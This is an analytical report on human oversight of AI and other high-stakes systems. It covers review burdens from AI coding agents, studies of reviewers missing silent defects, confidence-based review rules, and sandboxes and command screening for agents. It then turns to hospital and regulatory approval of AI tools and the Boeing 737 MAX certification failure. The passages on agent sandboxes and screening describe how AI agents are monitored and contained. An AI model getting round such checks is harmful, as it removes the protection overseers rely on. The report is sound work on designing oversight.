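Averages can also hide how unevenly teams benefit. CircleCI (2026), which sells automated testing, found that average throughput rose 59% in a year, while the median team's rose only 4%. The real gain could be smaller, because CircleCI counts runs of automated checks, and an agent that fails a test five times before passing adds six runs for one finished change.

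But in one study that followed 300 engineers at a technology company for a year, review time fell by 31.8% with AI, according to goncalovelosa in *Acceleration Whiplash*. AI therefore doesn't always lengthen reviews, although a single company that set out to integrate AI well may not be typical.

The share of developers who say AI saves them at least ten hours a week has also fallen, from 68% to 26% in a year, according to a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for development teams (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. If they do, a company that asks only its developers how much time AI saves will overestimate the benefit.

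*Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) divides the extra work into two burdens. The oversight burden is the effort of reviewing, repairing and integrating what the AI produces, and cognitive overload is the mental strain of sorting through its suggestions. For example, an engineer who asks for data validation code may get several versions with optional settings and have to work out which one fits the existing system.

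The distinction is useful but rests on little evidence. Garousi drew on eight sources found in the summer of 2025, seven of them blog posts and similar writing by practitioners. Only two of the eight discuss cognitive overload. Garousi also drew on experience from industry projects, and states that the article's claims aren't statistical.

Some of its advice is easy to try, such as asking the AI for one small function instead of a whole system and having senior engineers review code that affects security. Garousi also suggests fixed time slots for reviewing AI output. These would keep review from filling the day, but if the amount of code keeps growing, each change will get less attention.

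### How much review an AI agent needs

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for companies to measure how many of an AI agent's results people will have to check. The method, READY, sets a target for how often the AI and its reviewers together must be right, then finds the cheapest review rule that meets it. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells AI services to businesses.

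Researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records. One question is whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system has to find the relevant blood tests, apply the clinical definition and give a verdict with a percentage confidence. Under the review rule, verdicts above a certain confidence pass without review and the rest go to a clinician, which is a form of review by exception.

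Let *c* be the share of cases that pass without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the two systems mentioned earlier that were almost equally accurate but needed different amounts of review to reach 76%. The review rate was 39.2% with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. If each review takes ten minutes, that is about 65 hours per 1,000 cases with GPT-5.4 and 49 with Sonnet 5.

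The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Sonnet 5 is more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Working backwards from the formula gives an accuracy of about 84% for the answers Sonnet 5 did not send to review, and 78% for GPT-5.4.

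Chatrath and colleagues chose each confidence threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if they could be 95% confident that its reliability was at least 76%, so most of the reliability estimates are well above 76%.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
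| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 75.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Did not qualify |

The review rates alone can mislead. Qwen's confidence was a better guide to its errors than MiniMax's, but Qwen needed far more review because its nearest available threshold went well past the target. Gemini gave only five different confidence values, so meeting the target required reviewing everything. The limited choice of thresholds doesn't explain Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 5 went further past the target and still needed less review.

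The biggest weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewed cases would end up right 90% of the time. Physicians who approved draft messages caught only about 30% of the errors. If reviewers caught 30% of the AI's errors, and the AI was right in half the cases it sent for review, reviewed cases would end up right only 65% of the time, even if reviewers never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Neither Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.4 would then qualify. READY also leaves out waiting time, and the cases an AI is unsure about may well be the slowest to review.

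### Confident reviewers and silent defects

People who oversee coding agents can fall far short of 90%. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate programmers, six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it passed the check but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

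Participants failed to resolve 43 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the required check, so they weren't simply being lazy. But in 23 cases they did something generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, yet in five of these they didn't realise what it meant, and in four more they noticed the defect but didn't fix it.

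One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. The best test was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Participants had to think of what could go wrong before they could test for it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others, so practice at delegating work to AI doesn't seem to teach people how to check that work.

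Feedback may help people resolve silent defects. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of these defects they resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though some of the increase could be due to practice. Their confidence hardly changed, so it remained a poor guide to whether the code was right. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, ten rated their checking higher for the one they caught.

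People also seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this needs a larger study. If the result is confirmed, reviewers will be least careful with an agent that is nearly always right.

The tasks were short and nothing depended on them, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The share of defects resolved also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. We therefore can't infer much from the overall miss rate about how many defects a professional team would miss, but the experiment is good evidence that teams shouldn't use a reviewer's confidence to decide whether code is ready.

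### Fewer requests for permission

Coding agents can also ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. This gives the user many chances to stop a mistake, but most requests are routine, which can cause alert fatigue. The agent also waits until someone answers, so a request that appears just after the user goes to lunch can delay the work by an hour.

Products reduce these requests in two main ways. One is a limited workspace, often called a *sandbox*, where the agent can work freely on the files in one folder but needs permission to reach the rest of the computer or the internet. The other is automatic screening, where a set of rules or a second AI model approves routine commands and blocks suspicious ones or sends them to the user.

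Suppose an agent issues 200 commands in a day and the user takes ten seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 33 minutes. If 180 of them stay inside the workspace and need no approval, and screening passes 15 of the other 20, the user reviews the remaining five in less than a minute.

Screening works only if it detects that a command is dangerous, while a workspace limits the damage even when the danger goes undetected. But a workspace can also block something the agent needs, such as a software library from the internet, and users may then loosen the limits until they offer little protection.

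As with the physicians in Utah, a high approval rate could mean either that the commands are harmless or that users have stopped reading them. A company could find out which by having someone who doesn't know the users' decisions review a sample of the commands later.

Neither method does much about silent defects, because an agent can write faulty code without running a forbidden command. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is small, but these users seem to want to be interrupted less often and for more important decisions.

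A review at an early milestone may be especially valuable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using an AI model to label where each one went wrong. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A person who read the plan near the start might have caught some of these errors before the agents built on them. Because all of these runs failed, they can't be used to estimate how often an early check would interrupt a run that was going well.

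Undoing the work later by returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

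## How hospitals and regulators approve AI tools

If an AI tool gets the dose wrong for one kind of patient, it will probably make the same mistake with the next patient of that kind. System-level approval can catch the fault before anyone uses the tool. But approval also takes time and money, and a developer may change the tool a month after the committee approves it.

### One tool's path to approval

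A large health system in the American Southeast and Midwest has published its approval process, called FAIR-AI. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues designed it after interviewing 23 executives, risk and legal leaders, developers, clinicians and patients (*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, 2025). Several interviewees worried that a slow, bureaucratic review would leave the health system behind its competitors.

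Suppose a clinic there wants the hypothetical tool that drafts treatment plans for high blood pressure. A clinical leader becomes the tool's "business owner" and fills in an intake form. The form covers the problem the tool is meant to solve, its intended use, the expected benefits, the worst that could happen, the evidence from development and testing, and any approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Wells and colleagues think reviewers must be free to reject incomplete requests, because otherwise they lose time looking for missing information.

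A data scientist then answers ten screening questions, including whether the tool could do more than minor harm, whether it helps to diagnose or treat disease, and whether users will struggle to understand how it reached its answer. A single "yes" sends the tool to in-depth review. The blood-pressure tool needs this review because it recommends treatment and a wrong dose could do serious harm.

The in-depth review has 16 questions, and a single high-risk answer makes the whole tool high risk. For example, a tool is high risk if it takes actions that could harm patients' health without a person reviewing them first. Wells and colleagues decided against a points system because a tool with one serious danger could still get a good total.

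Reviewing individual cases therefore affects whether the whole system is approved. If a physician signs every blood-pressure plan, there is one less reason to rate the tool high-risk. But physicians who approved draft messages missed most of the planted errors, so a committee should ask how many errors the signers catch before it counts a signature as a safeguard.

The reviewers also decide whether the tool needs testing on the hospital's own patients. The Regulatory Review illustrates why it might with an algorithm for spotting pneumonia on X-rays, which did well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes one way to test a tool locally, called *silent deployment*. The tool runs on current patients, and the hospital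 records its output without showing it to the people making decisions. This avoids any risk of harm but doesn't show how physicians will respond to the tool's advice.

High-risk tools go to a governance committee with clinical, legal, ethical and technical expertise. The committee can allow the tool under high-risk conditions, limit it to a pilot or research study, or refuse it. An approved tool may still need a cybersecurity review and financial approval.

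After launch, FAIR-AI requires the business owner to confirm regularly that staff still use the tool as approved, that its data and the work around it haven't changed much, that it delivers the expected benefits, and that no new risks or regulatory concerns have appeared. The check is weak because the person who asked for the tool also reports on whether it works. FAIR-AI also has no set procedure for retiring a tool.

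### What a low-risk tool can skip

The table compares the blood-pressure tool with one that drafts appointment letters, assuming that the letter tool passes all ten screening questions.

| Step | Appointment letters | Blood-pressure plans |
|---|---|---|
| Intake form | Yes | Yes |
| Ten-question screen | Yes | Yes |
| 16-question in-depth review | No | Yes |
| Governance committee | No | Yes |
| Information label and repeated staff training | No | Yes |
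| Regular confirmation by the business owner | Yes | Yes |

About half of the tools reviewed so far have been rated low risk. Wells and colleagues don't give review times, but if the screen took one hour and an in-depth review took 20, screening 100 tools and reviewing half of them in depth would take 1,100 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for reviewing all 100 in depth.

This saving is worthwhile only if the screen puts tools in the right tier. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may rate the same tool differently, and they don't report how often low-risk tools later caused problems. The health system could check the screen's accuracy with little extra work by giving a random sample of its low-risk tools the full review.

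### Months from request to use

Some of the best evidence on how long it takes to get AI into hospitals comes from England. In July 2023, NHS England launched a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans at 66 hospital trusts, grouped into 12 regional imaging networks. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of the networks through interviews, meetings and documents.

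The programme expected networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools in December. The three networks studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, between four and ten months late. By November 2024, 16 months after the launch, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools, and by June 2025, 43 were.

Much of the approval work was duplicated. Suppliers had to pass national checks on medical-device rules, data protection and cybersecurity before they could bid. Each network compared an average of 6.6 bids. Every trust then ran its own data-protection and patient-safety approvals, and many couldn't or wouldn't accept forms that didn't match their own templates. The ten networks chose only two suppliers between them, so trusts often assessed the same product as their neighbours.

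Some local work was unavoidable because trusts used different imaging software, and engineers had to connect the AI to each system. There is much less reason for data-protection paperwork on the same product to differ between trusts.

Some trusts' governance groups also met rarely, so projects had to wait for the next meeting. If a committee meets once a month, a request that arrives at a random time waits two weeks on average, so three such committees in a row add about six weeks even if no one objects. One trust avoided this delay by having its clinical safety officer review the safety documents during an extended project meeting.

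The bid reviews weren't always very informative either. Some panel members received more technical paperwork than they could use, and some weren't confident they could tell the tools apart. Every panel had to consider equity, but this generally didn't change which tool it chose, and some interviewees called it box-ticking. Panel members thought seeing the tools run on local systems might have helped.

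Reviews were only one cause of delay. Losing bidders challenged decisions, winter pressures kept staff busy, and some trusts had no dedicated project manager. Ramsay and colleagues didn't measure how many weeks each problem added, so we can't tell from the study how much faster the rollout would have been with fewer approvals. Their later report, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), recommends simpler governance, but also more time and dedicated staff.

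The delay may have done patients little harm. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) found that, where this could be measured, the AI moved up the queue about 90% of the images with a high suspicion of cancer. But results varied between trusts, and the average gain in patients' health was negligible. A year's delay to a tool that saved many lives would do far more harm.

### What approval costs

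No good figures exist for the staff hours or cost of approving an AI tool. Wells and colleagues say only that FAIR-AI takes significant time and resources. The Nuffield Trust interview calls the English implementation costs "quite modest" for a radiology department, but those costs cover far more than approval, and the evaluators collected the data afterwards and found notable gaps. Some trusts took data managers, IT specialists or even clinicians away from their regular work to run the projects, and in some cases these staff members' inexperience delayed the launch.

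Research on medical AI seldom covers costs. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) found a formal economic evaluation in only 4 of the 275 publications they examined in detail. Without such figures, a hospital can't work out whether its AI review committee saves more than it costs, and neither critics nor defenders of these committees can prove their case.

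Approval is a heavier burden for small hospitals because most of the work is the same however many patients the tool serves. An approval that takes 100 hours works out at 36 seconds per patient if the tool is used for 10,000 patients, but 12 minutes per patient if it is used for 500. In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed published governance frameworks and found that most suited large academic health systems with many kinds of specialist. They propose a five-level scale so that smaller organisations can set realistic targets.

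Hospitals can also share the work. Cresswell, Mozaffar and colleagues (2026) compared Catalonia, Norway, Singapore and Queensland in *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches*. Catalonia validates tools centrally for its hospitals, and Norway's regions buy them together. Both have fewer than ten million people, and Cresswell and colleagues warn that similar arrangements would be harder to run in a system the size of England's. Hospitals that share the work still need to test tools locally, as the pneumonia algorithm shows, but a small hospital would not have to repeat the parts that don't depend on its own patients.

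### Fast committees and new bottlenecks

Halamka and Cerrato say in *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?* that Mayo Clinic's executive-led process reviewed more than 100 clinical AI applications in a single year, or about two a week. Staff may use complex tools that could affect urgent or critical decisions only if a qualified person reviews the output and makes the decision.

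Halamka is president of Mayo Clinic Platform, and the article presents the process as an early success. It doesn't report how long the reviews took, how many tools Mayo refused or whether approved tools later caused problems. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the committee that completed a hundred reviews was efficient or lenient.

Montefiore, a ten-hospital health system in New York, tried to speed up decisions by giving them to a small group. According to Becker's Hospital Review, its chief data and analytics officer, Sudipto Srivastava, told a conference in April 2026 that the group could move quickly, but clinical reviewers and those concerned with the return on investment reached different conclusions, which created a new bottleneck. Montefiore then brought everyone into the same room.

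This change seems sensible. A tool can help patients and still cost too much, so the two sides will sometimes disagree however the hospital organises them. In one meeting, they can at least settle the matter or agree on what evidence they need. Montefiore hasn't published its decision times, so the time saved by either arrangement is unknown.

Srivastava is now designing a third version with risk tiers. Low-risk proposals would get a rubber stamp, medium-risk ones a lighter review, and only the most complex or expensive ones a full discussion. If the rubber stamp really is automatic, it protects nobody and staff may still have to wait for it, so Montefiore could drop it and publish a list of the kinds of tool that need no approval.

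A committee can also review only the tools it knows about. Jeff Gautney, the chief information officer at Rush, a health system in Chicago, said on the same panel that software Rush already used had gained AI features through ordinary updates. For example, its DocuSign software became able to summarise contracts, which nobody at Rush had discussed. Rush had earlier set up an office to look for AI in its existing agreements.

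Clinicians may not know the rules either. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 48% of 355 American doctors and nurses used generative AI at work every day in March 2026, but only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on it. Some of the others may work for organisations that have a policy they have never seen.

### Little checking after launch

Hospital leaders increasingly doubt that clinicians can make up for a weak approval process by checking every output. On a panel reported by Becker's Hospital Review, Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said there are too few people to do that much checking. Michael Pfeffer, chief information and digital officer at Stanford Health Care, said that checking every output isn't feasible and isn't always necessary. He said physicians increasingly trust AI and won't check every summary and citation.

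Pfeffer may be right about what physicians will do, but the summaries contain errors. Stanford evaluated ChatEHR, its tool for searching and summarising patients' records, after a year and a half of use by 1,075 people. Halamka and Cerrato report that the summaries averaged 0.73 invented details and 1.6 other inaccuracies each. They treat this as reassuring, and most of the errors may have been trivial. Still, an average of more than two errors per summary is a lot if nobody checks for them.

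A hospital can estimate a tool's error rate by reading a random sample of its output. Suppose the blood-pressure tool is wrong 2% of the time and the hospital wants to know if that rate doubles. A sample of 500 plans should contain about 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds 16 or more, it will notice a doubling about five times in six and raise a false alarm about one time in 20. At three minutes per plan, reading the sample takes 25 hours. If the tool writes 1,000 plans a day, reading them all would take 50 hours a day.

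According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor W. Nicholson Price II also favours spot checks and random audits, and wants developers to test medical AI with little help from clinicians. But auditing 100 tools like this four times a year would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. A hospital with that many tools would have to audit the riskiest most often and rely on automatic measures or user complaints for many of the others.

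Many hospitals do far less. Hussein and colleagues report that most American hospitals use predictive models, but only about two-thirds of these hospitals check the models for accuracy and half check them for bias. In England, the evaluators were surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the chest tools. The programme had required trusts to report data on the tools' effects every six months, but many would have had to link records from several systems to produce the data. Whether trusts could do this was apparently not considered when deciding which ones to fund.

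*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review in which nearly all of 12 clinical AI studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch.

Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live is too strong, because it rests on only twelve studies and some of the hospitals may have monitored their tools without reporting it. Yesil's article also doesn't name the review, so the finding is hard to verify. But the finding agrees with the evidence from England and with Xu and colleagues, who found that research pays little attention to monitoring after launch. Even hospitals that want to monitor their tools have little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found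 that the evidence on specific methods was sparse.

One likely reason for the imbalance is that approval has a deadline and someone eager to see it finished, while monitoring and retiring tools have neither. Srivastava says Montefiore is "really good at addition" and "really bad at subtraction". One English trust stopped using its AI tool, but only because the supplier went bankrupt. A committee could make every approval expire after a year or two, so that the owner has to show that the tool is still worth using.

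### What regulators check first

In the United States, regulators often have not established that a medical AI tool works, though hospitals might reasonably assume they have. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* explains that the FDA's 510(k) route requires a developer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not to provide independent evidence that the device is safe and effective.

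Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested for effects on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed some studies, and there is little need for a mortality trial of software that measures an organ on a scan. Even so, a hospital can't take FDA clearance as evidence that a tool will help its patients.

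Some AI tools never go to the FDA. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside study. Hospitals used it as decision-support software without FDA clearance, so their own governance was the only formal check. This is a strong argument for local approval, provided it includes a test on local patients.

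### The EU's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between developers and users. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 covers the organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals. According to Cognizant, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents immediately.

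Neither article requires a physician to approve every output of a medical tool. A hospital could comply by combining review of individual cases, sampling and alarms, as long as these suit the risk. The duty to monitor may matter more in practice than the duty to appoint an overseer, because many hospitals currently neglect monitoring.

The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028. A delay gives developers and hospitals more time to prepare, but those that have already invested in compliance gain little from it.

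Estimates of the cost of compliance vary widely. When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission estimated €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that this figure included the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch. Makers of medical devices already need such a system, so the €400,000 figure is a poor guide to their extra costs. All these estimates predate the final law, and none is based on what companies have spent.

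The Commission also estimated that human oversight would cost each user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, this pays for 125 to 200 hours, enough to check 2,500 to 4,000 outputs at three minutes each. A busy hospital tool could produce that many outputs in a week. The estimate is realistic if staff check only a sample, but far too low if the hospital wants a person to read every output.

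### Approving changes in advance

Developers update AI tools much more often than manufacturers redesign pacemakers, and a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new FDA review. The agency aims to decide 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to respond. A developer that made a significant change every three months could therefore have an application pending nearly all year.

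A December 2022 change in the law lets developers avoid some of these repeat reviews by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the blood-pressure tool might allow retraining on new patient records, provided the new version makes no more dosing errors than the old one on a fixed set of test cases. Extending the tool to pregnant patients would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

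This arrangement saves work for both the developer and the FDA while keeping the check, because the developer must still test every new version against limits agreed in advance. It suits predictable changes, such as retraining, better than a switch to an entirely different AI model. It relies on the developer to run the tests honestly and on the FDA to have chosen limits that matter.

Hospitals still have to deal with each update, because a new version can be more accurate on average but less accurate for one hospital's patients, and the hospital's committee approved only the old version. The hospital could keep a few hundred past cases with known answers and run every new version on them before physicians start using it. Repeating the test would take very little work once the cases were prepared. The developer would also have to tell the hospital about an update before installing it, which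 the hospital could require in the contract.

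## Aviation and nuclear power: delegated and risk-based oversight

A regulator can save itself work by letting the company that wants an approval do much of the checking. American aviation has worked this way for more than 50 years, because manufacturers know their aircraft better than officials do and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner. American nuclear regulators save work by giving every plant a minimum amount of inspection and sending more inspectors to plants with problems. Each system has had a serious failure that investigators reconstructed in detail.

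### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

An American airliner needs three kinds of approval: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*).

In 2005, the FAA set up Organization Designation Authorization, a programme that lets a manufacturer's employees do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The company still pays these employees, but they judge whether its designs meet federal rules. The FAA meant to tier oversight by risk, delegating reviews of well-understood or low-risk designs and keeping reviews of new or safety-critical ones for itself.

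The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. That share is not alarming in itself, since American airlines had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. Many of those flights used designs that predated the delegation programme, so the record can't prove that delegation is safe. But it suggests that which tasks are delegated matters more than how many.

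### How a dangerous system got through

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

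MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, activated more than 20 times before Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and four times before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Risk tiers are unreliable when the applicant can influence the tier by choosing how to describe the product. Boeing's MCAS was a new system that could take over part of the flying, so it should have received the FAA's closest attention. But in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting's minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed with the plan, and neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as safety-critical.

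Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA noticed the danger. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee found that four of the FAA's representatives knew about this test, but found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Neither concern reached the FAA. Its rules didn't always require representatives to pass on such information, so the fault remained even though some of them had noticed it.

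The FAA also made decisions with outdated information. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Prosecutors later alleged that Boeing had failed to give essential details about MCAS to the FAA group that evaluated it, according to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021).

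Pressure may explain some of the silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show whether pressure changed any decision about MCAS. Keeping the work inside the FAA would not have removed the problem, because the committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787 airliner.

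Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is severe, but an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general supports several of its main findings. The auditors found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's structure didn't make the delegated staff independent enough. They also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The guidance for that process didn't adequately cover new technology in an existing model, so better compliance would not have been enough.

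### What the failure cost

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. In January 2020, Boeing estimated the total cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997* (2020). FlightGlobal breaks this down into $8.3 billion in concessions to customers, $6.3 billion in higher production costs and $4 billion for halting production and restarting it slowly. The estimate was probably too low, because Boeing assumed that regulators would approve the aircraft by the middle of 2020, which they didn't. It also left out the cost of lawsuits by victims' families, according to CBS News.

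Boeing also agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal investigation. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* lists $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a penalty of $243.6 million. The airline payments may overlap with the concessions in Boeing's own estimate, so adding the two totals could count some money twice. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 the Justice Department agreed in principle to drop a revived fraud charge if Boeing paid and invested another $1.1 billion.

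With losses this large, even an expensive review could pay for itself. Suppose a more independent review added $100 million to the cost of every new aircraft model. By the break-even rule, it would be worthwhile if it prevented an $18.6 billion loss in more than one in 186 models, even without counting any deaths it prevented.

Nobody knows whether aircraft would have been safer if the FAA had done all the approval work itself. The 737 MAX shows how delegated approval can fail, and it was not the only failure. The 787, which Boeing also developed under the delegation programme, was grounded for three and a half months in 2013 after battery fires. But two groundings can't establish a failure rate or settle how the FAA would have done alone.

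### Taking delegation away and giving it back

Elias explains that a law Congress passed in December 2020 made it illegal to interfere with delegated staff, for example by putting undue pressure on them. It also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. According to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*, the FAA must now approve each delegated employee directly and appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with them throughout certification. Employees can raise concerns with these advisers without going through their managers, although Boeing still pays the employees' salaries.

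A manufacturer can also influence tests that the regulator runs. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. This was a sensible response to the 787's production problems but had little to do with MCAS, because inspectors who compare a finished aircraft with its approved design can't catch a fault in the design. They can also miss production faults, because a finished aircraft's interior covers many important parts. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing, although the FAA had been issuing the MAX's certificates itself for more than four years.

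The FAA has since returned this work to Boeing in stages. From September 2025, the two issued certificates on alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) said this would let inspectors spend more time on the production line. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) returned the task to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, after finding comparable production quality over eight months whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

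Alternating weeks are a better test than regulators usually run before they relax a check, because the FAA and Boeing worked on the same production lines in the same months. But the FAA's announcement doesn't give defect counts, so outsiders can't judge how close the results were. Boeing also knew it was being evaluated. And if both sides miss the same defect, their findings will be comparable even though both are wrong.

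Airways points out that the decision concerns individual aircraft and does not mean that Boeing is certifying the designs again. Boeing's wider delegation never ended, and the FAA renewed it for three years in May 2025. The business aviation association NBAA (2025) reported in November that the FAA had extended the programme to some certification of pilots and other aviation personnel.

*Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, wants aircraft to be certified faster, partly because of foreign competition. According to the article, Boeing's MAX 7 received its certificate in August 2026 after more than eight years, and the 777X is more than five years late.

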